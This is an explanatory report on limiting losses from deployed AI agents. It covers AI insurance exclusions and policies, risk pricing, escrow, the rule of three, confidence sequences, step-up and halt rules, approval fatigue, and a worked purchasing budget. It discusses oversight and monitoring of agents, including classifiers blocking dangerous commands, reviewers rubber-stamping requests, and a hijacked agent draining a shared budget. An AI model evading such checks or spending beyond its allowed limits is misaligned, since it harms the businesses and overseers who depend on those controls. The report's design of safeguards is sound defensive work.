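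The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI. But its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains why the nuclear scheme would be hard to copy. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. By contrast, a defect in a popular AI model could harm thousands of companies with no common regulator, and officials would struggle to certify that one event caused their losses. A backstop would mainly keep insurers selling policies after a disaster, and would do little directly for a furniture maker with a $1 million leak.

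### What deployers can buy in late 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI and so covered it by default, which insurers call silent coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of them, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The form's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. If a clerk wrongly promised that a cot was safe and a child was hurt, the furniture maker's policy might pay, but with this exclusion it might not pay if an AI agent had written the same promise.

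Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. CSIS quotes a filing by W. R. Berkley that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer's accusation alone could remove cover. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. These figures count filings rather than policies, and an insurer may not use an exclusion it has filed. AIG obtained permission to use one but said it had no current plans to do so. Trout and colleagues report that in March over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still in silent coverage. Many deployers may therefore not face an exclusion until they renew their policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients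 probably aren't covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they are covered.

Cyber insurance may not cover these losses, because it usually pays after a security event such as unauthorised access, and an agent that emails a customer file is using access the company gave it. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording to address autonomous systems. CSIS relays advice to security managers to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's actions.

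Specialist sellers now offer policies written for AI. In January Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation, with backing from Lloyd's. The start-up Testudo sells cover for lawsuits over generative AI. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the business and its model, but an hour is hardly enough to test an agent. In November the insurer Cowbell launched a standalone AI agent liability policy for smaller companies (Rosanes, 2026).

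| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Others' claims over an agent's wrong decisions, misuse of tools or data leaks, among other failures | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI systems | Up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that misses an agreed accuracy target | Needs a target that both sides can measure |
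| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |
| Cowbell | Liability for AI agents | Aimed at small and medium-sized companies |

Sellers of AI insurance benefit when businesses worry about exclusions, and Armilla's announcement describes traditional insurers as retreating and urges brokers to tell clients about AI policies. Its list of covered failures is still useful because it shows whose losses the policy pays for. Nearly every item concerns a claim by a third party or an investigation by a regulator. If the furniture maker's agent sends $7,500 to a fraudster, the loss is the company's own, and a liability policy might pay nothing. CSIS notes that cover for lost financial assets usually requires a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't have. The spending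 cap limits what the company can lose in payments, and a liability policy pays for some of the harm to others.

*AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that another start-up, Harbor, wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has just raised $10 million. A buyer should ask who would pay if several of Harbor's customers had large claims at once.

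Suing the model's provider is rarely a substitute for insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says other providers offer comparable terms. A furniture maker that pays $6,000 a year for its model could recover at most $6,000 for a leak that costs it $1 million, unless the claim falls under a separate promise, such as protection against copyright claims.

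### Can insurers price agents?

Because claims records age so quickly, Trout and colleagues would base prices largely on realistic tests and red teaming. Insurers would repeat the tests about every quarter, require customers to meet a technical standard, and eventually monitor agents through data from model providers. The proposed premium is

(severity × probability × usage × system factor × sector factor × common-cause factor) / (1 − profit margin)

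Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends 20,000 messages a year, one message in 100,000 leaks data, and each leak costs $100,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. With a 10% discount for good safeguards, a 50% surcharge for common causes, no adjustment for the sector and a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $30,000.

The rate of one in 100,000 is hard to estimate. If the insurer tested 10,000 messages and saw no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, the same formula gives a premium of $900,000. An insurer can use tests to price common mistakes this way, but the premium for rare ones depends mostly on the insurer's judgment.

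Trout and colleagues also point to cyber insurance, where the gap between the insurers with the lowest and highest losses relative to premiums grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They attribute part of the gap to some insurers choosing customers carefully and helping them with security. But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and a year of large random losses would widen it even if all insurers were equally careful. CSIS cites a less favourable study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025), who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

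Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about records, provided the agent has a narrow role. The role must fix the type of task, limit the agent's permissions and produce comparable traces, meaning records of the agent's messages and use of tools. Their method rates each action on how irreversible it is, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. An action that only reads data scores zero. The method combines these scores with the customer's assets to estimate the probability p and size S of a loss. The expected claim is

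p × v × (1 − r) × average of min(max(S − deductible, 0), limit)

where v reflects how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent and r is the share the customer keeps. The premium adds a margin for costs and an extra charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

They tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average pricing error, one price for every user of a product | $17,700 per task |
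| Average pricing error, price based on traces | $569 per task |
| Expert review of 300 loss estimates | 295 accepted unchanged |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of coding tasks, after adding controls | 72% lower |

The fall in pricing error is less impressive than it looks. Xu and colleagues had no settled insurance claims, so they used fixed rules to calculate the "true" losses from the same traces and customer details used to set the trace-based price, which was therefore bound to come close. The expert review supports the rules, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. When they checked the trace score against actual failures in 5,000 coding tasks, it ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

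The result on controls is more useful to a deployer. Accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the system paused risky tasks for review. It reviewed 19% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers reviewed 51% to achieve the same reduction. These losses are also calculated, so the 72% may not apply to real losses.

Better prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With the largest charge for extreme losses, premiums covered claims and administrative costs 79.8% of the time, and the higher prices drove some buyers away. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers still need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for losses that share a common cause.

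The two groups disagree mainly about how long a record stays useful. Xu and colleagues' pricing theorem assumes that tasks are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change, which is the assumption Trout and colleagues reject. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays 100 invoices each working day and the company replaces the model every four months, so each version handles about 8,000 invoices. An error that occurs once in 1,000 invoices would appear about eight times, which is enough to set a rough price. An error that occurs once in 100,000 would probably never appear. Xu and colleagues are therefore plausibly right about routine mistakes in narrow jobs, and Trout and colleagues about rare disasters. A deployer shouldn't treat a low premium as evidence that its agent is safe, especially if the policy has a low limit.

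### Escrow and collateral for single jobs

Annual policies are poorly suited to insuring a single job by someone else's agent. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard in *Quantifying Trust*, a set of rules for holding and releasing money for each job. Some of the researchers work for companies that build payment and trading systems for agents, so they have an interest in the standard's adoption.

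If the user risks only the fee, as when paying for a slide deck, a third party holds the money in escrow. It releases the fee if an evaluator approves the work and otherwise returns it to the user. Escrow cannot protect money that the agent needs before it can do the job, so the standard adds an underwriter. In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars.

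1. Andy and the agent's provider sign an agreement, and Andy's $2 fee goes into escrow.
2. The underwriter reviews the job and asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for collateral of $1.
3. If both accept, the agent receives the $10. If either refuses, the job goes ahead only if Andy agrees to bear the full risk.
4. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator checks the result and either releases the fee or returns it to Andy.
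6. If the agent has caused a loss that the agreement covers, the underwriter pays Andy the loss or the limit, whichever is smaller. The provider can lose its collateral.

If the whole $10 disappears, the underwriter pays $10, keeps the $1 of collateral and the $0.20 premium, and loses $8.80. It avoids losing money on average only if such failures happen in no more than about 2.2% of jobs, so it still has to estimate how likely they are. If the provider posted the full $10, the underwriter would need no estimate, but few providers would want to tie up that much money.

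Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an assumed average failure probability of 15%. When the underwriter knew each job's true probability and charged no markup, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Doubling the premium cut the share of jobs with cover from 45% to 13%, and users' losses then fell by only 24%. These losses exclude premiums, so the net benefit to users was smaller. Demands for collateral also kept some risky jobs from going ahead.

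In another run, the underwriter mistook every risky job for a safe one. Its prices fell and the share of jobs insured rose to 82%, but its losses reached $67,483. An insurance product can therefore be popular while it is about to fail, and its customers may not find out until they make a claim.

The simulation can show how markups, collateral and mistaken estimates affect one another, but not how often real agents fail. Because each simulated job fails independently, it also leaves out the common causes of failure that worry insurers most. Hua and colleagues regard estimating the risk, rather than moving the money, as the main obstacle. The escrow part doesn't need that estimate, so a furniture maker that hires an outside agent to design a catalogue could use it to avoid paying for work that never arrives. If the agent needs $20,000 before it can start, however, the company would still depend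 on the underwriter's ability to pay.

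## Raising and cutting the budget as experience accumulates

After 300 payments without a mistake, the furniture maker will probably want to give its agent more freedom. If each payment independently has probability p of being bad, the chance of 300 clean payments is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% if p is 1% and lower if p is higher, so the company can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

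Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general bound. They set the chance of n clean runs equal to α, the accepted chance of error, and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When α is 5%, its natural logarithm is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%.

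Multiplying this rate by the cap on each payment gives a bound on expected loss, as with the timber importer's shipments. If no payment can exceed $200, the bound after 300 clean payments is $2 per payment. If a single payment could take the whole daily budget of $20,000, the bound after the same 300 payments would be $200 per payment.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 60 of the agent's 3,000 clean payments went to new suppliers, the bound for new suppliers is about 5%, compared with 0.1% for all payments.

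The count also depends on how hard anyone looked for failures, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for medicines. If the company's checks find only half of all bad payments, the true bound is twice as high. A payment should count as clean only after someone has matched it to the goods and the bank statement.

### When a clean record stops counting

Suppose the 300 payments came in ten batches, and the invoices in each batch shared a template, so the agent would read them either all correctly or all wrongly. The company then has only ten independent runs, and the bound is 26%.

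A record can also be too short to reveal the loss the company fears most. An agent that pays one false invoice per 1,000 payments on average has a 74% chance of making 300 payments without paying any. Large frauds may be better counted by week than by payment, and 300 clean weeks take nearly six years. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as the average American driver.

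In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful response, even if it hasn't yet produced one. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The furniture maker could similarly show its agent each forged test invoice hundreds of times, and might find one that the agent pays once in 500 attempts. But the method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who keeps changing his wording.

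Changes to the agent cause a different problem. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list changes that can make an old permission out of date, including changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its sub-agents. Moving from drafting an order to sending it can also require a new decision, even if the software is identical. They don't think every change should cancel a permission, and would specify in advance which changes it can survive. For a purchasing agent, the company could use these rules:

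| Change | Effect on the count of clean payments |
|---|---|
| A new model | Restart at zero |
| New instructions or stored memories that affect payments | Restart for the payments affected |
| A new way to pay, such as a credit card | Start a separate count for it |
| A new sub-agent | Start a separate count, within the existing budget |
| Larger payments or a new kind of supplier | Start a separate count for them |
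| A new season with the same suppliers | Keep part of the count |

The company should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, so that the model can't change without its knowledge.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, show how to keep part of a count of clean runs when conditions change. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confidence in advance that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. They calculate that 1,000 clean winter runs count as much as about 120 clean summer runs. The car stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work, so we can't use this figure to decide how much credit to carry over to a new model.

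### Checking the record every day

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a single sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks every day and acts on the first favourable result has many chances to be wrong. With a standard interval for an average, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19% over ten evenly spaced checks and about 37% over a hundred.

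The rule of three remains valid under daily checking if the company keeps one count from the first payment and abandons it at the first failure. An agent with a failure rate above 1% then has less than a 5% chance of reaching 300 payments without a failure, however often the company checks. This limit no longer holds if the company starts a new count after each failure. At a failure rate of 1%, each count has a 4.9% chance of reaching 300, so the chance that at least one of 20 counts does is 63%.

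The company can correct for this by making each new count longer. It could require 368 clean payments at first, 437 after one failure, 505 after two, and about 69 more after each further failure. The chance of error is then 2.5% for the first count and halves with each new count, so the total stays below 5%.

For records that include losses, the company can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often someone checks it. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) gives the condition that such a sequence must satisfy:

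P(the interval contains the true mean at every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

where t is the number of runs so far. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several ways to construct one. For independent losses between zero and a cap B, one of their formulas gives a margin on each side of the observed mean of

0.85 × B × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t]

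For the timber importer, with 1,000 runs each capped at $50,000, the confidence sequence has a margin of about $3,260. A two-sided Hoeffding interval has a margin of about $2,150 but is valid at only one check. The wider confidence sequence lets the importer raise the budget on the first day the upper limit is low enough. A confidence sequence can also allow for an agent whose average loss changes, but it then covers the average over past runs, and an updated agent may do worse than that average.

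### A step-up rule

The furniture maker can base its rule on the cost of a human check. Its agent makes about 100 payments a day and saves $1,000 a week in clerical work, or $2 per payment. It should pay an invoice without approval only if the expected loss is at most $2. Until then it prepares a draft, which a clerk checks and pays. To let the agent pay invoices of up to L dollars alone, the company needs n clean payments or drafts in the new size range, where

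3/n × L ≤ $2, so n ≥ 1.5 × L

| Size of invoice | Clean payments or drafts needed | Invoices of this size per day | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 | 300 | 75 | 4 |
| $200 to $500 | 750 | 15 | 50 |
| $500 to $1,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 250 |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

If the company replaces the model every 80 working days, the agent can complete only the first two steps. It would then pay 90 of the 100 daily invoices without review, and the clerk would check the other ten for about $20 a day. A $7,500 timber invoice would always need approval, which seems right when a check costs $2.

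The agent would complete the second step on day 50 and lose it 30 days later. To avoid this gap, the company could have the new model draft payments in the background before the switch. It could also test the model on old invoices whose outcomes are known. A year's archive holds about 1,500 invoices between $500 and $1,000, just enough for the third step. But last year's invoices don't include this year's frauds. And if staff keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it handles the archive perfectly, the archive is no longer a fair test.

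The agent should not decide whether it has earned a larger budget. Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may request more authority and its results may count as evidence, but it can't judge that evidence or change its own ceiling. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which a person still approves every job the agent submits. Its developers would drop this requirement for a class of actions, such as resubmitting a repaired job, only with evidence that the agent can do it reliably without correction. At the furniture maker, the total can't rise above $20,000 a day however well the agent performs, because that limit is based on what the company can afford to lose.

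The step-up rule does not account for anything the company knew about the agent beforehand. Bishop and colleagues instead start from the probability that a system has no fault that could cause the failure. If that probability is 92%, a company that wants to be 95% confident of avoiding a failure can allow five times as much further operation as it has already seen without one. At 82%, it can allow only the same amount as it has already seen, and at 50%, only a fifth of that amount.

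Few deployers could justify choosing one of these figures over another. Bishop and colleagues think only very simple systems, such as some safety monitors, could plausibly have a substantial chance of being free of faults, so their method suits a payment gateway better than the agent that uses it. The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and a single failure removes all the confidence gained.

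### Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent can't work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation by counting its clean runs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can't learn by trial and error because one mistake may be irreparable. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's chance.

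They first prove that in general the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions where the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions, and the small risks add up. To avoid this result, they make three main assumptions:

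- The mentor follows a fixed policy.
- An action that the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. As the number of rounds T grows, the total regret goes to zero, which is stronger than the usual guarantee that only the average regret per round does.

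The agent still has to ask often. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed share of rounds with a question falls roughly as

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper limit on the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help is 10% after a million rounds if n is 1, and 72% if n is 10. A real agent might ask less often. But an invoice has far more than one relevant feature, so the theory gives a deployer little reason to expect questions to become rare soon. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards. Average regret and the rate of questions still go to zero, but the difficulty with many features remains.

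Asking for help in unfamiliar situations is useful even without the theorem, provided the company measures familiarity well. For example, the agent should treat any new account number as unfamiliar, however ordinary the rest of the invoice looks. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a clerk who accepts forged invoices will accept them too.

### Cutting, halting and restarting

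Zhang and Zhang would allow an agent's authority to shrink at any time but grow only on specified evidence. This makes sense for the furniture maker, because halting its agent for a day costs about $200 in clerical work, while leaving a faulty one running could cost $20,000. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above 1%, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify it.

Restoring the budget requires evidence that the fault is gone, and gathering that evidence takes hundreds of error-free payments. A plausible explanation and a fix are not enough, because Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may not reduce the failure rate.

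| Event | Immediate response | Who may restart it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a false invoice or the wrong account | Halt all payments | The owner, after someone finds the cause. The agent returns to drafts with a new count |
| The ledger and the bank statement disagree | Halt all payments | The bookkeeper, after tracing the difference |
| Someone changes the model or tools without approval | Drafts only | The owner, after a new count |
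| The gateway blocks three requests in a row | Halt until someone reads the requests | The bookkeeper |
| The agent makes a duplicate payment | Lower the limit by one step | The bookkeeper, after a longer count |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who oversee an agent should not benefit from approving its output. The workshop manager waiting for timber should therefore be able to halt the agent but not restart it.

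### Approval fatigue

Frequent halts and requests could teach people to approve without reading, making the human check worthless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

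An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six, so adding a tired reviewer barely helped. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But other work is consistent with this result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the actions had been approved automatically.

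Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust. The company should not count a draft as clean just because the clerk approved it.

Sending fewer requests is the most direct remedy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage, cut requests by 84%. The step-up rule also reduces the clerk's load, eventually from 100 drafts a day to ten. The form of the request may matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

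Halts should be rare enough that each gets a proper investigation. If most turn out to be false alarms, the company should change the trigger at a scheduled review, when nobody is waiting for a delivery. It should also be careful not to replace the agent's usual controls with weaker ones after a halt. Claude Code returns to manual approvals when its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but manual approvals were the weaker check in Anthropic's own experiment. A payment system can avoid this problem by stopping entirely.

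The company can test its clerk's attention by occasionally planting a false invoice among the drafts, with its payment disabled. If the clerk approves one, the company should not count any draft since the last test the clerk passed until someone else has checked that draft.

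## A worked budget for a team of purchasing agents

AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and companies have to decide how much authority to give them. This example uses an invented company that makes electronic controls for greenhouses. It has 20 agents, each of which buys the parts for one product and can place orders of up to $8,000. The company has $4 million in reserves, but its bank can call in a loan if they fall below $3.6 million. The company can therefore lose $400,000 before it reaches that limit, and replacing that money would take about a year's profit, so its loss capacity is $400,000 a year.

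### From loss capacity to a daily ceiling

The company first holds back $100,000 for harms that a daily purchasing cap cannot see:

- $50,000 for the deductible on its liability policy, in case an agent leaks suppliers' bank details or makes a false promise
- $32,000 for first orders from new suppliers
- $18,000 for slow overcharging by suppliers it already uses

Purchases from bad suppliers count toward the daily cap, but they look ordinary when a buyer reviews them, and the budget refills long before anyone notices the loss. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, with about a quarter of the suppliers fraudulent. The models made 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, and 943 of these were for an item the model bought from the same supplier at least twice. More than half the money these suppliers received was for defective goods,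 and no message identified which supplier had sent a bad batch.

The greenhouse company therefore allows only one order from each new supplier until the goods pass inspection. Up to four such orders can be open at once. If a delivery fails, the company doesn't reuse the $8,000 budgeted for that order until the following year, so new suppliers can cost it at most $32,000 a year.

Overcharging is harder to limit. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested fraud checks on simulated purchases, using payment records from the company they work for. The checks flagged 3% of cases in which a genuine supplier charged 15% to 70% too much, compared with 6.5% of honest cases. If the greenhouse company pays its largest supplier $2,000 a day at prices that are 15% too high, it loses about $260 a day, or $65,000 a year. Comparing prices with a rival's quote every quarter would cut that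 loss to about $16,000. The $18,000 is still an estimate, because several suppliers could overcharge at once.

That leaves $300,000 for failures that a review of recent orders would catch. A buyer checks each day's orders within two working days, so faulty agents could use three daily budgets before a halt. The company allows two such episodes a year, which gives a ceiling of

$300,000 / (3 × 2) = $50,000 a day for the whole team

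The second episode has to be the last, so the company will withdraw the agents for the rest of the year if it happens.

### Twenty caps or one shared budget

A single order can be $8,000, so a cap of $10,000 a day for each agent leaves little room beyond one large order. With 20 agents, however, the same cap allows $200,000 of spending a day, or $600,000 over a three-day episode. A trial with five agents would not reveal the problem, because they could spend only $50,000 a day. In the simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget*, separate caps that were safe with ten agents failed with 50.

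A shortage of memory chips could make all the agents buy at once. Iuorio's *Memory is Breaking Product Plans* cites estimates that contract prices for DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory, rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. If each agent responded with an $8,000 order, separate caps would allow all $160,000. A shared ledger would accept six full-price orders, for $48,000, and refuse the seventh, leaving $2,000 for small purchases.

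The first six orders to reach the ledger may not be the most urgent, so a buyer has to look through the other 14. The company also keeps each agent's $10,000 limit within the shared budget, because without that limit one hijacked agent could use up the day's budget and stop the other 19 from buying anything.

### Charging less for orders that can be cancelled

Many of the company's suppliers accept cancellations before shipment for a 20% fee. The purchasing manager suggests counting these orders against the budget at 20% of their price. An $8,000 order would then use $1,600, and $250,000 of such orders would fit under the $50,000 ceiling.

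If cancellation fails once, the company could lose $250,000 on one day's orders, five times the intended amount. Three such days could cost the company $750,000, nearly twice its annual loss capacity. It might recover some of the money by using or reselling the parts, but their price may have fallen by then.

The discount is most likely to fail when the agents are buying the most. Iuorio, an executive at the components distributor Avnet, reports that as memory became scarce, suppliers more often required orders that customers couldn't cancel or return. Avnet gains when customers commit early, which could bias this account, but a supplier with more buyers than stock has an obvious reason to ask for such terms.

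Even charging the full price to the ledger can be too little, because some suppliers now set the final price at shipment, according to Iuorio. In his example of a product's costs, memory goes from $5 to $20. With the same fourfold increase, six orders of $8,000 each could cost $192,000 in total. Every order therefore needs a written maximum price, and the ledger should charge that maximum.

Recoveries after fraud also vary too much to justify a discount. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2025) found that 41% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payments fraud in 2023, but only 22% did in 2024. In its next survey (AFP, 2026), organisations with revenue under $1 billion were much more likely than larger ones to bear the whole loss.

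The company can raise the daily ceiling without the discount by reviewing orders faster. If a buyer checks each day's orders by the end of the next day, faulty agents can use only two daily budgets, and the ceiling rises to $75,000. This takes no more work, but a buyer must be free every day. Even a same-day halt would raise the ceiling only to $150,000, so faster review cannot make $250,000 of orders safe. In any case, the company has to keep charging orders to the budget at full price.

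### Starting at $20,000

The $50,000 daily ceiling depends on halting the agents within three days, which the company has never had to do. If a halt took four days, two episodes could cost $400,000 and leave nothing in the budget for the other harms. The company therefore starts with a ceiling of $20,000 a day.

| Daily budget | Slowest halt that $300,000 can cover | Loss from two three-day episodes | Ordinary orders left for buyers |
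|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 7 days | $120,000 | $15,000 a day |
| $35,000 | 4 days | $210,000 | None on an average day |
| $50,000 | 3 days | $300,000 | None unless demand rises by over 40% |

The lower budget delays ordinary work because normal demand is $35,000 a day, $15,000 more than the budget allows. If the excess orders waited for the next day's budget, the backlog would reach $300,000 after 20 working days, so buyers have to place those orders themselves.

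Suppose the average order is $1,000, a buyer needs six minutes to place one, and buyers cost $40 an hour. Placing the 15 leftover orders then costs $60 a day in staff time. Suppose also that the buyers place them the next morning, and that a day's delay costs 1% of an order's value in express freight and idle workers. That adds $150 a day, for a total of $210 a day, or $52,500 over 250 working days.

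The 1% is a guess, and the true figure depends on how much stock the company holds. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which one agent kept 0.89 days of stock although deliveries took 1.32 days. It had to make emergency purchases on 72 of 90 days, which cost about $11,900. Claude Fable 5.1 kept 1.40 days of stock and spent $10 on emergency purchases. A spending cap did not cause the first agent's shortages, but a cap that delays orders by a day could have the same effect on a company with little stock. The buyers should therefore start each morning with the parts that will run out first.

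Raising the budget to $50,000 would save nearly all of the $52,500, but a full three-day episode could then cost $90,000 more. The increase is worthwhile if full episodes happen less often than about once every 21 months. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about five years without an episode, so estimating the rate still requires judgment.

The company can test the other assumptions, and it should raise the budget first to $35,000 and then to $50,000 only if all of these hold:

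- **Halts are fast enough.** The company plants false orders without warning the buyers. They must halt the agents within four days for the first increase and three for the second. Even ten successes in a row would be weak evidence, so the drills have to continue after the increase.
- **The ledger works under pressure.** When all 20 agents place test orders at once, it never accepts more than the budget.
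- **The ledger is complete.** For 60 working days, its orders match the suppliers' confirmations and the bank statements.
- **The company needs the room.** Buyers are still placing useful orders that the budget refused.

Under a step-up rule, a long run of good orders can justify letting agents place more kinds of orders without approval. It is not on the list because it does not make a halt any faster.

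### The budget on one page

Heng recommends naming an owner for every limit that several agents share, so the table starts with one.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Owner | The purchasing manager runs the budget, and only the finance director can raise it |
| Loss capacity | $400,000 a year |
| Held back | $100,000 for the insurance deductible, new suppliers and slow overcharging |
| Ceiling | $50,000 a day for all 20 agents together |
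| Starting budget | $20,000 a day, with no carryover |
| Limit per agent | $10,000 a day, within the shared budget |
| Largest order | $8,000, including delivery, with a written maximum price |
| Charge | The maximum price, with no discount for cancellable orders |
| New suppliers | One order each until the goods pass inspection, and four open at once |
| Orders over the budget | A buyer decides, and the ledger records them separately |
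| Bans | Changing a supplier's bank details, deleting records, sending supplier data to outsiders |
| Enforcement | A gateway reserves the charge before it sends an order, and sends nothing if the ledger is down |
| Review | A buyer checks every order within two working days |
| Halt | Any buyer can halt all the agents, and the budget stays closed until the finance director reopens it |
| Second full episode in a year | Withdraw the agents until the next year |
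| New model or new tools | Return to $20,000 and repeat the tests |

### Signs of a badly set budget

The purchasing manager should look for the following signs once a month. If each sign automatically halted the agents, there would be too many false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven checks, each set to flag 10% of honest activity, together sent 47% of it to review.

- **A drill takes longer than three days.** The ceiling is too high, and the company should recalculate it at once. If the halt took five days, the ceiling is $30,000.
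- **The agents never come close to the limit.** If they have not spent more than $38,000 in a day for months, a budget of $50,000 adds $12,000 of exposure a day for nothing.
- **Buyers approve nearly everything the ledger refuses.** Either the budget is too low for ordinary work or the buyers have stopped reading the requests.
- **Emergency purchases and express freight are rising.** Delay is probably costing more than the company assumed.
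- **Staff complain that the agents leave work unfinished.** They may be blaming the model for orders that the cap blocked, a mistake that Nabi and colleagues warn about. The ledger's record of refusals would settle the question.
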